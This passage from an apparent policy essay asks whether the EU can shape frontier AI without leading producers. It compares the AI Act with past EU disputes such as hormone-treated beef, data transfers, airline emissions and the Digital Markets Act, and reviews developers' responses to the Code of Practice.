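Thorbecke notes that China's official account of the talks had one line on AI, calling for keeping the technology "always under human control". The line does not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI. These statements are good evidence that both governments see a danger in uncontrolled military AI, but weak evidence that either has accepted a limit.

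Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), and China's official summary made the same point. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI. The promise therefore required little change from either side.

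Two months before that agreement, China declined to make a similar promise at a conference in Seoul, where 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding text on human control of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Britain and the Netherlands helped host the conference. China made the promise only in bilateral talks with the United States, in which no European government took part.

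## What happened when earlier European rules met foreign pressure?

The EU applied its rules to foreign companies long before the AI Act, and foreign governments have often tried to stop it. In several of these disputes, as with frontier AI, Europe had no leading producer. If a rule-maker needs such a producer to win, the EU should have lost those disputes.

### Beef: a ban that Europe paid to keep

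From January 1989 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, a common practice in the United States. The US government responded with 100 per cent duties on roughly $100 million a year of European food. In 1996 it took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and dropped the duties. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that Europe had not based its ban on a proper assessment of the risk.

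The EU lost a WTO case over its ban on hormone-treated beef but kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators let the United States retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada against a smaller amount. The United States put 100 per cent duties on goods including Roquefort cheese, foie gras, truffles and mustard. In a 2009 settlement with the United States, the EU kept the ban but opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle not treated with hormones. The United States had lifted its duties by 2011.

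Europe could afford the retaliation, which covered less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the nearly $200 billion of European goods that the United States was importing each year. WTO rules also capped it at the arbitrators' estimate of lost American beef exports. The ban did little to change American farming, because ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones for Europe and keep treating the rest.

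### Chemicals and chargers

REACH, the 2006 chemicals law, requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance in the EU each year to register it and supply data on its safety. The George W. Bush administration lobbied against the proposal for years through American embassies, and in 2006 the United States and a dozen other governments jointly asked for changes.

Some of the most effective opponents of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, were European. Europe had the largest chemical industry in the world, and in 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany warned the Commission that the plan could damage it. Before passing the law, EU lawmakers reduced the testing required for substances produced in small volumes. Foreign governments complained about REACH in WTO committees, but none brought a formal case, and foreign companies registered their chemicals. Having producers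 at home did not make REACH easier to impose, because it gave foreign critics allies in Berlin and Paris.

The common charger rule met much less resistance. A 2022 EU directive requires phones, tablets and many other devices to charge through a USB-C port, from December 2024 for most of them. Apple, whose iPhones used their own connector, argued that the rule would hold back innovation and create waste, but no government threatened Europe over it. Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline, although it could have kept the old connector outside Europe. Zach Meyers, writing in Competition Policy International, counts this as a recent success for the Brussels effect and notes that Britain was considering the same rule.

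Apple had already moved its laptops and most of its tablets to USB-C, so the directive may only have brought forward the iPhone's switch. But the EU set the rule even though Europe no longer had a phone maker of comparable size, Nokia having sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

### Data transfers and American intelligence

Since the 1990s, EU law has barred companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so in 2000 the two sides agreed on a scheme called Safe Harbor, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles.

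In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies were collecting from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook could not protect his data from those agencies. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance.

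Meta, Facebook's parent, told investors in 2022 that without a new data-transfer arrangement it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe, but it continued to offer both. That October, President Joe Biden signed an order limiting electronic surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and creating a body to hear complaints from Europeans. The Commission approved a third arrangement on this basis in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

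This is the most encouraging precedent for Europe in AI, because the American government changed the rules for its intelligence agencies even though the EU had no rival to Facebook or Google and the dispute was about national security. According to Meyers, some large companies also applied parts of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, everywhere they did business.

The concession has weaknesses, though. It came nine years after Snowden's revelations, and data kept crossing the Atlantic for most of that time because companies relied on standard contracts. The Commission had also been more willing to compromise than the judges, twice approving arrangements that EU courts found illegal. Any president can revoke Biden's order, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed three members of the board that helps oversee it.

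### Airlines: a victory in court and a retreat

In the EU's emissions trading system, companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From January 2012 the EU extended this requirement to every flight to or from a European airport, whatever the airline's nationality. The rule covered the whole flight, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for its emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic as well as Britain, although at first it would get most of the permits free.

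American airlines sued, but in December 2011 the Court of Justice held that the EU could set this condition for using European airports, even though most of the emissions happened elsewhere.

Foreign governments then took up the airlines' opposition to the EU's emissions trading scheme. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to join the scheme without official permission. Later that month more than 20 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and drew up a list of possible countermeasures. India told its airlines not to hand over their emissions data. Airbus said China was holding up orders for 45 aircraft worth about $12 billion, and together with several European airlines it asked the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to help resolve the dispute. In September the US Senate voted to let the transport secretary forbid American airlines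 to comply with the scheme.

On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed to suspend the rule for flights into and out of Europe. The pause was supposed to last a year, while governments negotiated a worldwide scheme, but the EU kept extending it. In 2016 negotiators agreed on a scheme in which airlines pay to offset part of the growth in their emissions. It is much weaker than the EU's system, which still applies to flights within Europe.

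Unlike a lawsuit or a tariff, a national ban on compliance makes it impossible for a company to obey both governments. In 2012, a Chinese airline could not pay the EU's charge without breaking Chinese law, so the EU would have had to fine it, or ban it from European airports, for following that law.

The Court of Justice sided with the European rule in the airline case, as it had in the privacy cases, but only the privacy rulings prevented European leaders from giving way. The airline ruling allowed the EU to charge foreign airlines, so politicians were still free to stop. The privacy rulings barred the Commission from approving the transfers, so leaders who wanted to end that dispute needed concessions from Washington.

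### The Digital Markets Act and American tariffs

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", online platforms so large that other businesses depend on them. Most gatekeepers are American. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. It also fined Meta €200 million for making people choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising.

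By then Washington was already threatening to retaliate. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, traces the dispute to a presidential memorandum of February 2025. In July 2025 the US and the EU made a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland that capped American tariffs on EU goods at 15 per cent. Euronews (2025) reported that their joint statement mentioned "unjustified digital trade barriers" only in connection with network fees and electronic transmissions, and that the EU's digital laws seemed to have survived intact. But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the deal contained language against discrimination towards American digital companies, according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

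The threats and the fines have alternated ever since.

| American threat | What the Commission did next |
|---|---|
| February 2025: Trump's memorandum against foreign fines and digital taxes | Fined Apple and Meta in April |
| August 2025: extra tariffs on every country with digital taxes or rules | Fined Google €2.95 billion in September under ordinary competition law, and Elon Musk's X €120 million in December under its content-moderation law |
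| December 2025: fees or restrictions on European service companies | Fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the DMA |

The December threat came from Greer's office, which named European companies that could suffer, including Siemens, Spotify and Accenture (Corlin, 2026, *One year on, is the Turnberry deal already at risk?*). *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that officials in Brussels and national capitals privately thought such attacks were more likely to hinder than help their efforts to cut regulation, because nobody wanted to be seen giving in.

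The Google fine of 23 July 2026 brought the strongest reaction so far. Ambassador Greer said that real dialogue about the DMA "can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president put tariffs on countries whose trade practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. He said the fines "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

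When the EU removed its own duties on American industrial goods, lawmakers gave the Commission the power to suspend the deal if the United States broke the 15 per cent ceiling or discriminated against European companies. Yet Corlin also reports that the Commission seemed willing to accept new American tariffs, whatever the reason, as long as they stayed under the ceiling. As with beef, the EU has been more willing to accept duties than to change the law. In November, USTR (2026) moved towards new measures against 14 economies, including the EU, but cited excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules, as the grounds.

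#### Has the pressure softened enforcement?

There are signs that foreign pressure has delayed enforcement of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Commission opened DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google on the same day in March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta after 13 months and Google after 28, although the law sets a target of 12. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, cites earlier reports that the Commission held back the Google decision because it feared Trump's reaction. Officials denied this and said the cases were complicated. Google was also proposing changes throughout, so the delay alone is weak evidence of foreign pressure.

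The fines are also small. €890 million is about 0.3 per cent of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, while the DMA allows up to 10 per cent. Still, Google faces further penalties of up to 5 per cent of its daily worldwide turnover if it does not comply. It had also begun to test changes to its search results, which the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes as "substantial progress".

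Companies have mostly kept their changes inside Europe. Apple, for example, opened the iPhone to rival app stores in the EU but not in the United States. Google did change its app-store fees worldwide in June 2026, and developers can now send customers elsewhere to pay. But Google had also lost a US case over the same practices to Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, so EU rules were not the only cause. Jack Galloway and William Echikson of CEPA repeat a Brussels joke that the real enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is happening in the United States.

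American critics say that the law singles out their companies and weakens them against China. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, states that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the DMA, a year's work for 355 engineers. That is a substantial amount of work, but Meta has more than 70,000 employees. ITIF also objects that American companies have paid 83 per cent of all GDPR fines while supplying 10 per cent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. This doesn't show bias, because American platforms hold far more Europeans' data than most other companies. Google alone has 87 per cent of the European search market, according to CEPA.

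The DMA now directly affects frontier AI. A week before the fine, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) set out binding measures that give competing AI services the same access to Android phone features as Google's Gemini has. Greer called the Commission's recent measures on Android and search a forced transfer of technology. But the companies best placed to use the new access include OpenAI and Anthropic, so American companies have reasons to disagree with each other about this rule.

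#### Smaller countries gave way sooner

Greer's office also promised similar treatment for any country that copied the EU. According to Galloway and Echikson, South Korea's government has refused to move forward with its online platform bill because it fears harming its trade with the United States. Japan passed a much narrower law than the DMA. Britain has a law like the DMA, but in early 2026 its regulator accepted non-binding promises from Apple and Google instead of imposing requirements. Galloway and Echikson also point to a general turn towards economic growth and to new competition from AI, so American pressure is only part of the explanation.

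Canada is a clearer case. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its new tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The United States buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports and about a fifth of the EU's.

### Why did the EU postpone part of the AI Act?

The Digital Omnibus of 2026 delayed the AI Act's rules by 16 months for high-risk uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI inside products such as medical devices. People disagree about whether this was a retreat under foreign pressure, as in the airline case.

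The argument that American pressure influenced European AI rules rests mostly on timing. In February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that Europe should ease its regulation of technology, and in the same week the Commission dropped its proposed directive on liability for AI. In early July the Commission ruled out any pause in the AI Act. It made a trade deal with Trump later that month, and in November it proposed a delay to the Act.

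But the dates also fit other explanations. The Act's technical standards were late, and the Commission's original proposal would have started the high-risk rules once those standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers later made those dates fixed. If the aim had been to please Washington, the Commission would have had little reason to link the delay to standards.

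Europe's desire for growth predates the American campaign. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, two months before Trump won his second election, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed restrictive and inconsistent regulation for part of Europe's weakness. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes how the report, lobbying by large technology companies and the fear of falling behind all pushed Brussels towards looser rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

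The rules the EU left alone are better evidence than the dates. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on the big American developers. It also did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The relief went to high-risk uses, where many affected companies are European banks, employers and manufacturers. Lawmakers also added a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*).

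Missing standards probably determined which rules the EU delayed and for how long, and the wish for growth won the delay enough votes. American pressure may have sped up the Commission's change of mind in autumn 2025, but the delay would probably have happened without it. These causes cannot be fully separated, and Csernatoni notes that some European experts think American interests have largely promoted the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

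The postponement may also matter less than either side suggests. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act is too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give the EU more time.

### What the cases have in common

| Rule | What it required of foreigners | Who resisted, and how | Could companies treat Europe separately? | Strong European industry? | Who gave way? |
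|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone-treated beef (1989) | Untreated cattle for beef sold to Europe | US and Canada: duties on European food | Yes | Yes | Neither; the EU kept the ban, accepted duties and later opened a quota |
| Data transfers (1995) | Protection for Europeans' data abroad, even from intelligence agencies | US government and platforms: lobbying, talk of leaving | Partly, at a high cost | No | Mostly the US, after two court rulings |
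| REACH (2006) | Safety data for chemicals | US and a dozen others: lobbying, WTO complaints | Partly | Yes | Foreign companies, after the EU softened the draft |
| Emissions trading for airlines (2012) | Permits for whole flights | China, India, the US and others: bans on compliance, frozen Airbus orders | Yes, only flights to or from Europe | Yes | The EU |
| Common charger (2022) | USB-C ports | Apple: lobbying | Yes, but Apple chose not to | No | Apple, worldwide |
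| DMA (2022) | Open app stores and fair search results | US government: tariff threats | Yes | No | Undecided; companies have changed some practices, mostly in Europe |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (2024) | Risk management for sensitive uses | European and American companies, US government: lobbying | Depends on the product | Mixed | The EU delayed them, mostly for its own reasons |

Europe did not need a leading industry to influence foreign companies. In the three cases where it had none, foreign companies changed at least what they did in Europe. The one rule that clearly collapsed was in a sector where Europe was strong, and China's threat worked because it could hurt Airbus. A successful industry gives a rule-maker expertise and a place in negotiations, but foreign governments can also threaten that industry.

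Whether sellers could separate Europe from other markets affected how far a rule spread, but had little to do with whether it survived. American ranchers kept one practice for Europe and another for home, as Apple did with its App Store, but Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide.

The outcome depended largely on who resisted. Companies acting alone generally lost, even ones as large as Apple. The EU had much more trouble when governments resisted, especially when they forbade companies to comply. It held out better when retaliation was small or when its courts had left it no choice.

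Seven cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and the sample is skewed because it includes only disputes that became public. A plan that officials quietly dropped because they feared Washington would not appear in the table, so the EU may look more resistant to pressure than it is.

### How far does this carry over to frontier AI?

These precedents contradict the simple version of the argument, that a state must have producers of a technology to govern it. They are weaker evidence on whether influence falls as AI becomes more capable, because beef and phone chargers did not become more important to American security while the EU was arguing about them.

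The EU also had substitutes for the products or could do without them. Europeans had plenty of their own beef, and nobody threatened to stop selling them phones or chemicals. Of the cases in the table, Meta's talk of leaving came closest to a threat to withhold a product, and European politicians doubted that it was serious. A threat to withhold frontier models is credible because in June 2026 the US government cut Europeans off for 18 days.

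Retaliation could cost far more than it did over beef. WTO arbitrators capped the retaliatory duties in 1999, but the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, and the tariffs Trump threatens have no such cap. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on all of them by one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year, more than three times the combined DMA fines on Apple, Meta and Google, though American importers would bear part of it. These tariffs would fall on cars and medicines, so lacking a leading AI industry does not protect Europe from them.

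Another difference is that frontier developers replace their best models often. If an order about one model took as long as the DMA decision on Google, it could arrive long after the company had retired that model. A rule on how a developer manages risk can avoid this problem because it also applies to the next model.

The duties on frontier developers have the same awkward reach as the airline rule. They apply once a model enters the European market, as the permit requirement applied once an aircraft landed, but they also cover what the company did earlier in California. European judges accepted that reasoning for airlines in 2011, but foreign governments did not, and the EU's lawmakers were free to retreat. They could do so again, since no court has held that the EU must supervise frontier models, and in 2026 they needed only about seven months to amend the AI Act.

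## Have companies and governments outside Europe followed the AI Act?

Most of the leading American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, but few governments have passed a law that resembles the AI Act. Companies and governments acted for different reasons, so the evidence about each should be considered separately.

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Euronews reported 26 early signatories in August 2025, so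 a few may have left since, though the Commission warns that some names can take time to appear.

The AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs the EU's code of practice, so signing commits it to less than it might seem. The European Commission checks signatories mainly against the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still end up comparing its measures with the Code's. Signatories can also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. They may withdraw at any time. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

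The signatures are good evidence that American developers want to keep selling in Europe and prefer a predictable way to comply, but weaker evidence that they do comply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission has questioned whether leading developers disclose enough about their training data, because their disclosures are vague.

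Meta objected to the EU's Code, but in September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta therefore does not object to every safety promise. But the American commitment is voluntary, while signing the EU's Code is one way to comply with a law that carries fines.

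### Did any developer change what it does worldwide?

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows what the EU's Code has added to the company's written rules. It serves as both the safety framework that California law requires and the public summary that the Code requires.

Much of the framework's wording comes from one law or the other. Its headings "systemic risk identification", "systemic risk analysis" and "systemic risk acceptance determination" are the names of three commitments in the Code. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, comes from California's law. The framework also follows California's law in covering some models that OpenAI uses only internally, out of concern that a model might get around human oversight.

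The part of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework most likely to reflect European influence is its section on harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's behaviour, for example in an election. The Code makes this one of four risks that developers must assess, while California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Critics had noticed that OpenAI dropped manipulation from its older Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (Marchetti, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). OpenAI included it in the new framework a year later, and EU law is the most likely reason.

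The change is small, however. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory. It sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It also argues that monitoring a model after release deals with manipulation better than testing it beforehand, so the Code may not have led to any new pre-release tests.

Labelling AI-generated content may be another case. OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI had also endorsed a second EU code, on marking AI-generated content, and says it is working to extend its marking to more kinds of output, including text, in line with that code. A hidden watermark stays in a recording wherever people share it, so users outside Europe would benefit too. But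 OpenAI had already been working on such labels for years.

| OpenAI's practice | Before the Code | Since the Code | Likeliest cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, since 2023 | A second framework for legal duties | EU and Californian law |
| Manipulation as a risk category | Dropped in April 2025 | In the new framework, without danger levels | EU Code |
| Risks from internal use | Partly covered | Written into the new framework | Californian law |
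| Outside experts test models | Yes | Yes | Little visible change |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Mainly images | Audio added, text in progress | Earlier plans and a second EU code |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that the Code will affect outside testing more than OpenAI's record suggests. It describes the Code as an emerging reason for developers to test more consistently, because signatories must have independent evaluators examine their models if they can find qualified ones. This would matter most for companies that test less than OpenAI does.

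The Code's list of risks also appears in a template from METR (2025), an American testing non-profit that does not sell models. Any developer can use the template to write a safety framework. The August 2025 version links to the Code's safety chapter, and a November version names the same four main risks as the Code, including manipulation. A developer that fills in the template will adopt some European categories even if it has never read the Code.

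Nobody outside the companies can say whether the Code has changed any decision to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks are hard to assess because most are recent, little information about them is public and there is no standard outside audit. A company can also revise its framework without changing how its staff test models.

Researchers disagree about how easily developers can confine such changes to Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both positions. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation, whereas the GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that handled personal data. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which is expensive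 to vary by region.

OpenAI's framework contains evidence for both sides. Most of it adds new paperwork to practices OpenAI already had, which supports the first argument. But OpenAI does not describe a separate European version of its risk assessments, and it commits to not releasing a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. If it kept that commitment because of a European rule, Americans and Indians would be protected too.

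### Influence or parallel invention?

Developers had promised much of what the Code requires before the EU wrote it. In September 2023 METR, then part of another organisation, proposed that developers state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy that month, and OpenAI did so in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. The final Code appeared in July 2025. That month, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched existing company practices to its safety measures in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. If a company follows a practice that is older than the rule requiring it, this is not evidence that the rule influenced the company.

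Comparing dates is therefore the easiest way to test whether a developer followed the Act. Wording also helps, because people who invent the same safeguard independently rarely give it the same unusual name. The most convincing evidence would be a developer adopting an expensive measure it had resisted, in countries where no law required it. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation passes the tests of date and wording but not cost.

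It is hard to test the Code's effect by comparing companies that signed it with companies that did not, as a researcher normally would. Meta is the only large American developer that refused outright, and the AI Act applies to it anyway. Because Meta chose to refuse, it may also differ from the signatories in other ways. Meta and the main American signatories have also shared the White House commitment since September 2026, so an improvement in outside auditing next year could come from Washington, Brussels or the companies themselves.

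But a rule that only repeats a company's promise can still have influence, because it makes the promise harder to drop when it becomes inconvenient, as OpenAI did with its voluntary promise on manipulation. This influence would show mainly in promises that companies kept, so a survey of new practices would miss it. It could become more important as competition gives developers more reason to neglect precautions.

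### What does it mean when a company cites the AI Act?

The broadest figures on company behaviour come from a project that collects public statements and survey answers about how companies manage AI. Its first report was the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), written with UNESCO. A later analysis of 2,973 companies found that 47 per cent of those citing the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 2026). The foundation called this a visible Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

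The 47 per cent is a share of a small group. Only 13 per cent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those frameworks mentioned the Act:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 companies outside the EU, or 3 per cent of the sample, cited the Act. About 34 of them (35 per cent) were American, and roughly 18 of those were in information technology.

The share also depends on which companies are in the sample. If a quarter of them were based in the EU, about 15 per cent of the European companies and about 4 per cent of the others cited the Act. The 47 per cent would then be consistent with companies outside Europe mostly ignoring the Act.

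A citation shows that somebody at the company knows about the Act and thinks investors or customers will want to see it mentioned, but not that the company follows the Act voluntarily. Hajdari's article opens by stating that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but a Chicago company does if it sells a covered AI system in Europe. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) points out that a lender in the EU might rely on a credit score that a company calculated in Lagos, which could bring that company under the Act. It adds that companies outside the law's reach may still meet its demands because a customer's contract requires it, because they need to in practice to win European business, or because they worry about their reputation. These three reasons are forms of influence beyond the law's own reach, but a sentence in an annual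 report rarely shows whether a company is responding to one of them or to a legal duty.

A citation also doesn't prove that a company changed anything. Companies outside the EU that cited the Act were more likely than European companies to have basics such as an AI strategy and board oversight. But the Act may not be the cause, because large companies with big compliance departments are probably more likely to have these things and also to cite foreign laws. Thomson Reuters found that only 12.4 per cent of the whole sample had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and 72 per cent carried out no AI impact assessments.

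Almost all of these companies use AI but don't train frontier models, so the figures provide little evidence about the developers the argument concerns. Many of the companies were also preparing for high-risk rules that the EU has since postponed.

### Which governments have copied the Act?

In 2025 Anda Bologa of CEPA looked for countries that were following the AI Act and found few. Peru had two similar laws but weak means of enforcing them. Brazil and Canada were drafting similar laws. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter rules. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts most single-market law, so this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal.

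Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, after industry had weakened some of its rules for high-risk uses. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, adds that the bill's drafters wanted to protect fundamental rights more strongly than the EU had. Greenleaf counts Chile's bill as another that emulates the AI Act.

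South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It uses the EU's language of risk and transparency, but a developer of a "high-impact" system files a risk review with a ministry and needs no outside inspection. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU's maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, about 700 times as much. The South Korean law also comes with tax breaks and research money for domestic AI companies, which suggests that South Korea added some European vocabulary to an industrial policy.

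Bologa gives three reasons for the lack of imitators. The Act is so complicated that even European lawyers struggle with it. The EU also legislated before international talks had produced common principles. And the Act makes companies pay for audits and documents before they have sold anything, which puts off governments that hope to attract AI start-ups. Almada adds that some countries lack the experts to apply such a law, and that others want to write their own for the sake of digital sovereignty. None of these reasons depends on how capable AI models are.

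By August 2026 many more governments had written something about general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that 16 addressed at least three of four topics: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. This could change, as Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers.

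Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a legal concept to the AI Act. The term has spread further than the duties the Act attaches to it. Most of the definitions they found were in strategies and guidance, where a precise definition matters least.

#### California and New York

The laws closest to the EU's rules on frontier models come from American states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) named the EU and California as the two jurisdictions whose rules referred to such frameworks.

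The text of California's SB 53 suggests that its drafters worked mainly from American material. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, while the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk. According to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. SB 53's findings state that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she said it built on California's.

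The Californian law passed two months after the final Code appeared, and its drafters could have read every draft of the Code. The EU may have made their task easier by showing that developers would accept such duties. But the simplest explanation for the resemblance is that both texts drew on the voluntary frameworks that American companies had been publishing since 2023.

Colorado is a better example of European influence in the United States. In 2024 it passed a law on high-risk uses of AI that American lawyers described as following the EU's approach. Legislators introduced the bill after the EU's proposal was public, though the governor signed it a few days before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. States also develop their own approaches. In spring 2026 an Illinois bill that included third-party audits of model safety was awaiting the governor's signature, according to CIO Dive.

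### Two scholarly doubts about a Brussels effect for AI

Almada and Radu thought the AI Act might well spread, and worried that its approach to fundamental rights would spread with it. The EU had no general power to legislate on those rights, so it tried to protect them through a product-safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a toaster that might catch fire but not for a hiring tool that treats one group slightly worse each time, because no single decision does much harm. Some injuries to dignity or democracy also cannot be put into numbers.

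Countries that copy the Act also copy this weakness, and companies and citizens may assume that a product which passes European rules respects people's rights. Almada and Radu saw a further danger at the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, which was negotiating a treaty on AI. The treaty could have filled the gap, but the EU pressed for a text compatible with its own Act. The EU could then export its law while doing less to export the values behind it.

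This objection is stronger for hiring and policing than for frontier models. A large cyberattack or an engineered disease is closer to the accidents that safety law was designed for, but nobody can yet estimate well how likely such events are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no numerical limit on risk.

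Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU is setting a standard for others to follow. Political scientists use the term "experimentalist governance" for cases where several governments face the same uncertain problem, try their own solutions, and copy what works for the others. Crum argues that AI is such a case because nobody knows which rules work best. The AI Act also fits the description, since it sets out procedures and leaves much of their content to be decided later. For instance, the AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years.

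Ideas have moved in both directions. The Act's definition of an AI system follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Code's idea of safety frameworks came from American companies.

Crum's theory is hard to refute, though. It predicts that some rules will converge and others will stay different, so almost any pattern of laws would fit it. Crum also expects the AI market to be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. That is doubtful at the frontier, where three American companies lead. A concentrated market makes it easier for one strict regulator to affect everyone's product. Crum accepts that the two theories are points on a spectrum, and wrote in August 2025 that it was too soon to test the Act's effect.

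### Lost influence, or less than Europe hoped for?

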